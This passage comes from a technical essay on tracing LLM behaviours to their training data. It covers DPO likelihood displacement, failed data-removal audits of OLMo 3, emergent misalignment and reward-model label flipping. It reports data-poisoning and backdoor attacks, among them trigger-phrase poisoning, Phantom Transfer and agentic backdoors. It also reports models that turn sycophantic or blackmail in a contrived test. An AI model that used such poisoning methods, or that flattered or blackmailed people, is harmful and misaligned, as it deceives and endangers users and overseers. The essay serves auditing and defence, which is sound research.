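The signal for a group of comparisons is the average of $u_i$ inside the group minus the average outside it. As an invented example, suppose the features for refusing are active in 10% of winners and 60% of losers in comparisons about fictional crimes, which gives an average of −0.5. If the average elsewhere is −0.05, the signal is −0.45, and one would expect DPO to make the model refuse less often when a request involves a fictional crime. The subtraction matters because winners may activate more features of every kind by being longer.

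Bhalla and colleagues checked such predictions by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Dolci and comparing its answers before and after DPO. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in what changed, but they explained only 58% when predicting how answers to particular kinds of prompt would change. The researchers used prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for unfamiliar ones.

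The drop to 58% is the more important result. These kinds of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 comparisons. Behaviours learned from few comparisons are the most likely to be fragile and the hardest to predict.

The method did find behaviours that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, describes a group of comparisons that rewarded a narrow genre of toilet-humour fan fiction, which the model wrote readily after DPO. Another group taught it to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although broad tests of sycophancy showed almost no change.

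Training on Dolci also weakened safeguards, as training on the OLMo 2 comparisons had. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after DPO on Dolci or on Tulu 3, another open dataset. Bhalla and colleagues traced part of this to comparisons in which a fictional setting was used to justify the request. Ai2 (2026) says its open data and saved checkpoints made this work possible, because researchers could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official models.

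Bhalla and colleagues tried three ways to repair the safeguards: removing comparisons, changing activations during training, and subtracting a multiple of a concept's score from the reward. Subtracting from the reward worked most consistently. By increasing the multiple, a developer can make the model refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO, whereas removing comparisons can only stop the model from learning compliance from them.

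Narrow behaviours were harder to undo. The researchers tried to suppress four, but only the habit of adding invented web links to answers on sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount. The fan fiction partly persisted even after they removed the matching comparisons. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate good replies, and think that other comparisons about fiction may have amplified what it learned there. If so, removing comparisons alone might never eliminate the behaviour, because many of the examples that teach it are outside the preference data.

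Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how DPO would change broader traits of OLMo 3. For each of many values, they found a direction in the model's activations and measured how far the differences between chosen and rejected responses pointed along it. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, as Sun and colleagues point out, because most of the change came from the model refusing less often. If values that often lead to refusals fall together, a method that detects only the drop in refusals can still order many of the values correctly. The result fits what happened to the safeguards, but it is weak evidence that one can predict each value separately.

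Liu, Bhatia and colleagues reported a harder test in October 2026, in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. For each of 49 values, they used DPO to train a separate model on 4,000 comparisons that favoured that value, then measured the side effects on other values. For example, if a model acted on another value 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it had closed half of the remaining gap to 100%, which counts as 0.5. They repeated this with four starting models, and also with training on good replies alone.

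Similarity between the activation directions of two values predicted these side effects with a rank correlation of up to 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between their written descriptions. The activations therefore contain information that the descriptions lack, but most of the variation in side effects remains unexplained.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not give a support size, because the same average signal can come from all the comparisons or from a small fraction of them. Forecasts can still help an auditor choose which behaviours to test by removing comparisons and retraining.

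### When two refusals teach compliance

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the winning answer is relative to the losing one. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to some third answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that a single comparison can cause it.

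Researchers trained small language models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and called for a one-word answer. When "No" was the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in one model fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The explanation lies in how the model represents words. Each possible answer $z$ has a vector $v_z$. As training proceeds, the log-probability of a third answer changes in proportion to

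$$v_z\cdot(v_w-v_l),$$

where $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser, plus a term that is the same for all third answers. If the winner and loser are similar, what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards something else entirely.

As a simplification, suppose that words lie on a single scale, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the winner minus the loser is $-1-(-2)=1$, which points towards "Yes". Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 80% for "No" and 10% each for the other two. One unit of training in this direction adds 1 to the log-score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". The probabilities become 51% for "No", 47% for "Yes" and 2% for "Never". After a second unit, "Yes" is at 87% and "No" at 13%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8 to 59, so training is going well by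 the measure that DPO uses.

The experiment shows that one comparison can be enough to cause an unwanted behaviour if the model trains on nothing else. One comparison among 378,000 may not have the same effect, because the others also affect the same parameters.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic task. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, comparing pairs of each model's own answers. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the comparisons.

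To find the comparisons responsible, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score. Let $h_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the winner, and $h_l$ the same for the loser. The score is

$$h_w\cdot h_l-\|h_w\|^2,$$

and a higher value predicts more displacement. They tested it by training on batches of 512 comparisons from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the winners lost. Similarity of wording, by contrast, did not predict displacement. Because long losers tend to raise the score, they corrected for length before using it to filter data.

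Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of comparisons prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that, refusal rates dropped again. Although one comparison had been enough to cause displacement on its own, stopping it in the full dataset required removing about 85% of the comparisons by this ranking.

Later work changes the training objective instead of the data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that a simple change to DPO reduces displacement. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) notes that no general mechanism had existed to prevent displacement across the many variants of DPO, and proposes one.

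Displacement may also have contributed to OLMo 2's harmful answers. A toxicity judge would score two polite refusals the same, so filtering by its scores would leave such a pair in the data. The activation score might flag it. In the simplified example, the step from "Never" to "No" points the same way as the step from "No" to "Yes", so the cosine similarity is 1. Xiao and Aranguri's experiments don't separate these pairs from comparisons whose winner openly complied. An auditor could do so by removing each kind separately and retraining.

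## Habits of OLMo 3 that survive the removal of their likeliest sources

Deleting the highest-ranked comparisons removed much of the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 had learned from DPO. A similar approach mostly failed on OLMo 3. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post from July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits by deleting the training examples that seemed most responsible for each one and then retraining. The deletions clearly affected only refusal. For the other habits, they generally worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random.

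The OLMo 3 removal tests used demonstrations rather than comparisons. A demonstration is a prompt with a single answer that the model learns to imitate, and this stage comes before preference tuning. A behaviour can also survive the removal of comparisons, and the auditor then has to work out why. The rest of the data may support the behaviour just as well, the ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or the model may never have learned the behaviour from this data.

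### Seven habits and four rankings

Rosser and Lee started with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as it was after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They trained a small add-on to the model, using about 25,000 demonstrations, a 1% sample of the set Ai2 had built for the next stage.

They chose seven habits that seemed stronger after this stage than before it. The tuned model used more bold type, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned towards liberal politics, leaned towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, told users their feelings were valid, and refused potentially harmful requests while trying to redirect the user. For each habit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions.

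The researchers then ranked all the demonstrations for each habit in four ways. One ranking used influence scores, with an approximation to $H^{-1}$ called EK-FAC. Another used a probe. A larger OLMo model wrote some answers that showed the habit strongly and some that avoided it, and a logistic regression found the direction $\hat w$ that best separated the activations of the two groups. Each demonstration $x$ then got the score

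$$s(x)=\hat w\cdot\big(h(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is its average activation vector and $\mu$ is the average over all demonstrations.

The activation method instead used the change in activations over training. If $h_0(x)$ and $h_1(x)$ are the activations before and after training, and $\hat b$ is the direction of the average change on questions that bring out the habit, the score is $\hat b\cdot(h_1(x)-h_0(x))$. For the last ranking, Gemini 3 Flash rated every demonstration from −5 to 5 on how much it might encourage the habit.

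### No better than random removal

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of the demonstrations, retrained from the mid-trained model and asked the 100 questions again. They then did the same with the top 25%. Each time, they compared the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random demonstrations.

The habit of validating feelings is the most puzzling case. Only 50 demonstrations, about 0.2% of the total, contain the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". About 300 contain the word "feeling". The 2,500 demonstrations removed under each ranking could have included all of these, yet the retrained models told users as often as before that their feelings were valid.

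The probe seemed to remove the habit of citing ethical frameworks, but the model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other habits, so the training run had gone badly. An auditor who measured only that habit would have counted the probe as a success.

For the habit of presenting both sides, they also removed more and more demonstrations in the order of the judge's ranking. The habit weakened, but it did so just as fast when they removed demonstrations at random.

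The judge's ranking may have failed partly because the judge was instructed to ignore the topic of a demonstration and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user, hedging and uncritical acceptance. This approach might help find the sources of flattery, but it seems a poor way to find the sources of bold type. The other three rankings didn't depend on these instructions, though, and they also failed.

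With 100 answers per habit, a modest advantage over random removal would also be hard to detect. A rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so two models would have to differ by about 14 points for the gap to exceed two standard errors. "No better than random" is therefore a rough statement, though sampling error can't explain why the habits stayed so strong after removal.

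### Training on code alone

Next, Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared anyway. The model trained only on code in this stage leaned more towards liberal politics and presented both sides more often than the mid-trained model did. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings came back less strongly, and refusal did not increase.

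So they took the code-only data and added the demonstrations that the judge and the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Refusal returned, and it was more common than in the model trained on the full set without the top 10%. Since removing top-ranked demonstrations also weakens refusal, there is evidence in both directions. But the top 25% is about 6,250 demonstrations, so even refusal has not been traced to a handful.

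They also edited the training data. Bold type is easy to find in a text file because a pair of asterisks marks it, so they removed the asterisks and retrained the model. The share of answers with bold type did not fall.

### A test with known bad data

All four rankings might have been bad, so Rosser and Lee checked them on a case where they knew which examples were responsible. They used emergent misalignment, an effect in which training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They mixed 6,000 demonstrations of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half of the mixture according to each ranking, and retrained.

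| Ranking used to remove 6,000 demonstrations | Bad demonstrations left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked, but influence functions beat random removal by only 1.8 points. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so that gap is about one standard error, even before allowing for retraining noise.

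Influence functions also left fewer bad demonstrations than the activation method did, but twice as much misalignment remained. Either the remaining demonstrations had an unusually strong effect, or one of the runs gave an unusual result by chance. Either way, the number of bad examples a method finds is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it removes.

The control is much easier than the task it was meant to check. Half of the mixture was bad, the bad half was all of one kind, and each method could remove 6,000 items. A method that passes can find thousands of obviously bad demonstrations, but might still miss 50 about feelings among 25,000. A closer control would be to plant 50 demonstrations of some new habit in the real data, check that the model learns it, and see whether removing the top 10% gets rid of it.

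### Elicited or taught

Rosser and Lee think the mid-trained model already had most of these habits as part of how it behaves when it acts as an assistant. In their view, almost any chat data brings the habits out by making the model act as an assistant more reliably.

It's easy to mistake this for learning. Let $q$ be the share of a model's answers that are usable as an assistant's reply, and $h$ the share of usable answers that show the habit. If unusable answers never show it, the behaviour score is

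$$B=q\,h.$$

In these experiments, $q$ rose from 14.5% before training to 49% after. Suppose $h$ was 60% throughout. Then $B$ rises from 9% to 29%, although the model has learned nothing about the habit. Removing 10% of the demonstrations would barely change $q$, so even a perfectly accurate ranking could not get rid of the habit.

The researchers tested this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening, and separately by counting only its usable answers. Its scores moved towards the tuned model's on all seven habits, and for some the gap closed. A gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the three habits that code alone brought back least.

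In another test, the researchers took answers by Ai2's own tuned model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the same habits. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusal, so the researchers consider these to have been taught after mid-training. However, the text before the cut may contain other hints of the tuned model's style, so this test could exaggerate how much of this behaviour the mid-trained model had already learned.

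Elicitation can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model validates feelings. The model apparently learned that habit from the demonstrations, and kept it when the ones most likely to have taught it were removed. Rosser and Lee's other explanation is that demonstrations throughout the data each teach the habit slightly, though no reader would connect them with it.

Deliberate attacks show that this is possible. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even if those answers have nothing to do with the trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted this into a data-poisoning attack that survived all 11 defences they tried, including having another model paraphrase every sample. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution cannot do so reliably, and that removing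 individual tokens worked much better than removing whole samples. If every demonstration carries a little of a trait in a few of its tokens, ranking whole demonstrations is the wrong approach.

### Objections and limits

One reader of the post pointed out that OLMo's mid-training already contains much data similar to the demonstrations, which blurs the distinction between the two stages. Rosser and Lee agreed and said this was why they had repeated the main experiments on OLMo 3 from before mid-training. That model needed four times as much training to act as a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Removing the top-ranked demonstrations worked somewhat better on it, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data restored the habits less fully. Both results would be expected if mid-training had supplied part of the habits. But models that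 showed less of a habit were often worse assistants in general, so some of the improvement may not be real.

Another reader, who had worked on the phantom transfer attack, suspected the same cause in both cases. In this reader's view, training strengthens a whole persona that happens to like bold type or liberal views, and the features that evoke the persona are spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the researchers replied that the attack probably works through very subtle meaning instead. For example, if the planted trait is a liking for Catholicism, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document slightly favours it.

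The most damaging comment came from a reader who had attempted a quick replication of the bold-type result with Claude's help. The reader said that Rosser and Lee had stripped bold type only from the coding data, and found that removing it from the right data did reduce it in the answers. The reader also could not reproduce the original rise in bold type from 29% to 96%. With the usual chat formatting, the mid-trained model already used it in 69% of answers. The reader warned that the replication might be off, perhaps because the questions were different, but I would not put much weight on the bold-type result until someone settles this. The disagreement also shows how much the measured size of a habit depends on how one prompts the earlier model.

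The training setup also only roughly approximated the real one. Only 49% of the tuned model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the model Ai2 released, which learned from about a hundred times as much data. Habits that need more data to develop could not show up here, and in a full training run some of the seven might depend more on particular demonstrations.

### Emergent misalignment and the examples behind it

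In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the starting model rarely gives harmful answers and the bad data clearly causes the change. Even so, the misalignment doesn't depend on just a few examples.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 demonstrations of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the demonstrations hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The researchers repeated each removal with 12 combinations of starting values and data order.

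So the examples are unequal, but removing 1,180 well-chosen ones made a difference of only 5 percentage points. Training on subsets shows why. A random 5% of the data, or 295 demonstrations, produced about as much misalignment as the full set, so if the data were split into 20 such parts, almost any of them should be enough alone. When the researchers repeated the top-ranked 1% until the model had trained for the usual number of steps, those 59 demonstrations recovered most of the misalignment. A very small set can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour that survives the removal of a thousand examples.

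The ranking was informative throughout. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each tenth separately, misalignment ranged from about 20 points above a random tenth to 20 points below. They could not explain the differences well. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by those qualities had a smaller effect than choosing them by influence.

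They also mixed good advice with bad and compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. WildGuard told the two kinds apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions. Yet removing examples by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing them by WildGuard score. Rosser and Lee found the opposite, with the judge that read the text doing best and influence functions doing badly. The two experiments differ in the data, the amount removed and how the behaviour's gradient was computed, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in general.

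Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of half harmless examples and half bad ones, which were extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty arithmetic. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples sometimes gave a much more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", while the one trained on the selected part scored about ten times as high. Dilution explains some of this, since selecting the worst examples also leaves out most of the harmless ones, but it can't explain the differences between tenths of the career data, where all the advice was bad.

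### What a probe can and cannot find

Kowal and colleagues also worked out how probes relate to influence scores, which helps explain when a probe will fail. An ordinary influence score measures the effect of a training example on the loss for some chosen answer. That answer contains much besides the behaviour. In one of their examples, a violent answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and the influence scores pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their method replaces the loss with the activation along a direction $v$ that represents the behaviour:

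$$\psi_i=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector for a test question $x$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$.

Now simplify. Replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, and ignore the way the parameters connect the activations of one text to those of another. What remains is $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell_i$, which measures how strongly example $i$ pulls its own activations along $v$. That pull runs roughly from the answer the model would give now, $y_i'$, towards the answer in the training data, $y_i$, so the score becomes

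$$v\cdot\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

Dropping the second term leaves a plain probe, $v\cdot a(x_i,y_i)$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the probe, 142 seconds with the difference, and about 1,160 seconds with either kind of influence score. When the example is a comparison, the losing answer can replace the model's own answer, which gives almost exactly the activation score that worked on OLMo 2.

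The plain probe doesn't account for what the model would have said anyway, so it ranks an example highly even if the model has nothing left to learn from it. More seriously, it ignores the connections between texts, so it can find only examples that resemble the behaviour. It did well when the training data was close to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. When faulty arithmetic made the model malicious, the probe sometimes failed entirely, and the full method did better.

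Coding problems brought out liberal politics in OLMo 3, yet they contain nothing political for a probe or a judge to recognise. Influence functions could in principle find such examples, but they did no better than probes or judges on OLMo 3, which fits the view that no particular demonstrations were responsible.

A test on real chat data also fits, because a small part of the data was enough to bring out ordinary assistant behaviour. Kowal and colleagues used the plain probe to rank the English part of an open collection of human conversations, then trained a model on only the 5% ranked safest. That model and one trained on the whole English part both scored 67 for following instructions, up from 38 before training. The model trained on the 5% scored 0.8 for "evil", compared with 2.3 for the other.

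### Influence differs between models

Influence scores computed on a small model may not be reliable for other models. Paulo and colleagues compared the rankings these scores gave on models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For bad advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model agreed much better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

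When the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with Qwen's or Llama's scores, removing the most influential examples rather than the least influential usually made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

The seeds agree here, unlike in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, where scores from different training runs were almost uncorrelated. Those runs started from scratch, whereas every run here adapted the same trained model for a single pass, as preference tuning does. The agreement is therefore mildly encouraging for audits of comparisons, but it is only a correlation between estimates, and two seeds can agree on a wrong ranking.

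### Rewriting an answer instead of deleting it

Deleting an example may do little even when the ranking has picked the right one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by choosing examples with influence functions and then changing them in different ways. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied one behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

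For each model, they took the 2.5% of demonstrations scored as most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5% scored as most harmful. They deleted these demonstrations, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the answers, and compared each change with the same change to random demonstrations. All runs used the same data order.

Deleting or doubling the demonstrations had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to comply made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random demonstrations.

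They then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows safety scores on WildJailbreak, one set of harmful prompts. The model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.792.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Rated most helpful | Rated most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
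| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the demonstrations that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score by less than one point out of 100, while rewriting them to comply lowered it by 46. The ranking of demonstrations explains only part of that drop, since rewriting random ones to comply lowered the score nearly as much. The ranking did matter on HarmBench, another set of prompts, where the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 when the top-ranked demonstrations were rewritten and to 0.631 when random ones were. Rewriting demonstrations as refusals made the models much worse at handling harmless prompts that look dangerous.

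The size of the gap between deleting and rewriting is unsurprising, because rewriting an answer works like flipping a label. If a model already refuses 95% of the time, deleting a demonstration of refusal removes a push of only 0.05 on the log-odds, while rewriting it as compliance removes that push and adds one of 0.95 towards compliance. One rewrite then has the effect of about 20 deletions.

Rewriting an example therefore shows what a model could learn from it, but not what the model did learn from the original. An auditor should rewrite or flip comparisons to find out whether a hostile annotator could change a behaviour, but still has to delete comparisons to find out how many the behaviour needs.

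Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from June 2026, contains the clearest case of the two tests giving different results. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's demonstrations. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rarely when trained on OLMo's original answers, which other models had written. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the confusion, and using OLMo's answers for only those prompts prevented it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the confusion was almost as strong.

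They found the same pattern for 540 prompts involving role play and the model's tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. They think the model blackmails because it learns a general propensity for role play from Gemini's answers. When they removed the clearest examples of a trait, related behaviour in the remaining answers seemed to produce the trait instead. They could not tell whether the model was generalising from milder versions of the trait or inferring a whole persona from the rest of the data. They note that replacing an answer changes the model more than removing it does. They add that attribution methods usually simulate removing a small amount of data, so they are ill suited to behaviours that any large enough part of the data would cause.

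### What a failed removal test can mean

If a behaviour survives the removal of its top-ranked comparisons, an auditor needs further experiments to find out why. The easiest is to check whether the model learned the behaviour at this stage of training at all.

| Reason the behaviour survived | Control | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not learn it at this stage | Test the earlier model fairly, then train it on unrelated data | The behaviour is already there, or unrelated data brings it out |
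| The ranking was poor | Plant a few comparisons that teach something new, rank and remove them | The new behaviour survives too, though deleting the planted set ends it |
| Other comparisons teach the same thing | Split the suspected comparisons into parts and train on each part with unrelated data | Several parts each produce the behaviour, and unrelated data alone does not |

A fair test of the earlier model uses the same chat formatting, helps the model start its answers, and counts only the usable ones. Otherwise a difference in $q$ looks like a difference in $h$. For comparisons, a simple version of the unrelated-data test keeps all the texts but chooses each winner by coin toss. Winners and losers then have the same distribution, so by the formula for the ideal DPO solution, training should leave the reference model unchanged. If the behaviour still grows, the labels did not cause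 the growth.

This check could save a lot of effort on some models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models trained only on demonstrations scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. For those properties, removing any set of comparisons from a later stage would probably change nothing. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families, and OLMo's harmful compliance, which appeared during DPO, is a counterexample.

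The planted comparisons should be about as numerous and as subtle as the ones the auditor suspects. Every test should also include a random removal of the same size, since random removal alone accounted for nearly 5 of the 18.7 points in Rosser and Lee's control. When the suspected source is easy to describe, the auditor doesn't need a ranking. To test the habit of validating feelings, for example, the auditor could delete all 300 or so demonstrations that contain the word "feeling" and retrain. If the habit persisted, its source would have to be elsewhere in the data or in an earlier stage of training.

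The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 is the best case so far for applying these controls to real comparisons. It grew during DPO, so it did not come entirely from an earlier stage. Removing the top-ranked comparisons did not reduce it, and they concluded that it was spread across many comparisons rather than resting on a few. Their experiment with swapped writers supports this, because the difference between the two writers is present in about half of the dataset. Nobody has yet planted a small, known source of sycophancy in the same data to check whether their ranking would find it.

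## How few flipped or planted comparisons change a model, and what can be proved

Removing comparisons and retraining gives only an upper limit on support size. A lower limit requires a proof that no small set is enough. Such proofs exist for simplified models and for groups of models that vote. Most concern altered rather than removed data, so they are most relevant to careless or hostile annotators.

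### Flipping labels in a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how few wrong labels it takes to make a reward model worse at judging safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, starting from Llama language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activations into 16,384 features, then looked for those that differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated these features for relevance to safety and gave 32 the top rating. The highest-ranked feature responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

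Shi and colleagues then scored each comparison by how much more its winner expressed the safe features than its loser did, and how much less it expressed the unsafe ones. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models. As baselines, they flipped random labels, or the labels of the comparisons with the largest reward gap between winner and loser. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher.

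| Model | Selection method | 0.5% flipped | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Random | 93.2 / 91.9 | 91.9 / 89.9 | 92.0 / 88.3 | 92.8 / 84.1 |
| 1B | Reward gap | 89.9 / 88.8 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.5 |
| 1B | Safety features | 83.1 / 89.1 | 79.7 / 89.1 | 78.1 / 87.7 | 71.8 / 91.3 |
| 3B | Random | 94.7 / 90.2 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.9 / 89.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 |
| 3B | Reward gap | 93.2 / 86.6 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 54.5 |
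| 3B | Safety features | 86.9 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 |

*Safety / chat accuracy in %. With the original labels, the 1B model scored 92.3 / 89.4 and the 3B model 94.9 / 89.1.*

Random errors in 5% of the labels, about 5,100, hardly affected safety. But 510 flips chosen using safety features lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 9 points without changing its chat accuracy, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed the damage. When flips were chosen by reward gap, it took several times as many to lower safety accuracy by the same amount, and they severely reduced chat accuracy as well.

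The first 510 flips did about seven times as much damage per label as the next 4,590. In the length bias that Min and colleagues studied, by contrast, each batch of corrected labels gave roughly the same gain. Far fewer than 510 flips might therefore do measurable harm, but 0.5% was the lowest rate tested.

The number of labels that must be flipped also depends heavily on how they are ranked. When Shi and colleagues skipped the step that adapted the autoencoder to safety data, the first 510 flips lowered safety accuracy only to 91.1%. With 5% of labels flipped, the two versions had similar accuracy, at 73.8% and 71.8%.

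None of these results gives a support size. At 83%, the reward model still judges safety far better than chance. The experiment also flipped the top comparisons, which usually does more damage than removing them, as it did in OLMo 2. The tests covered only the reward model, not a language model trained on its scores.

The same scores can be used to clean data. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons, where the winner expressed safety least relative to the loser, raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Removing more than the lowest-scoring 4% helped less, perhaps because it also discarded rare borderline cases. These gains are much less certain than the damage from flipping. The safety test has 740 comparisons, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 1 point, and the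 paper reports two different results for the 8% removal (93.4% and 92.9% for the smaller model).

### A number or a share

If 510 flips do this much damage to 102,000 comparisons, would a dataset ten times as large need 510 or 5,100?

In the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of wrong labels depends on their share of the comparisons that bear on the same question. Suppose 100 comparisons show the same two answers to one question, and 20 of the labels are wrong. The fitted margin is $\log(80/20)=1.39$, which gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning. Adding 900 correct comparisons of the same two answers raises the margin to $\log(980/20)=3.89$, or a 98% chance. Adding 900 comparisons about something unrelated instead leaves the chance at 80%.

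The best-known evidence comes from pretraining, which doesn't use comparisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 100 documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

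They found the same when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on demonstrations. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether a trigger could switch off refusals. But the experiment always used equal numbers of planted examples and examples that taught the model to refuse, so only the amount of unrelated data grew. The result fits the Bradley–Terry example, since clean data hardly ever contain the trigger and adding more does not contradict what the planted examples teach.

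Planting a behaviour can take many more than 250 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden habit in how a model uses software tools, varying the number of planted examples and the amount of clean data separately. Success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and near the boundary between failure and success, the outcome depended on the random seed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), even 50,000 planted pretraining documents were too few for a more complex behaviour, which appeared on at most 1.4% of triggered prompts after later training. That result comes from a single seed.

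The evidence for preference data is thinner. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on comparisons, tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of planted comparisons and their effect. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. But as Souly and colleagues point out, neither this benchmark nor similar work on post-training varied the mixture of clean and planted data. In a dataset of fixed size, the number and share of planted comparisons rise together, so these results, like those of *SAFER*, can't separate their effects.

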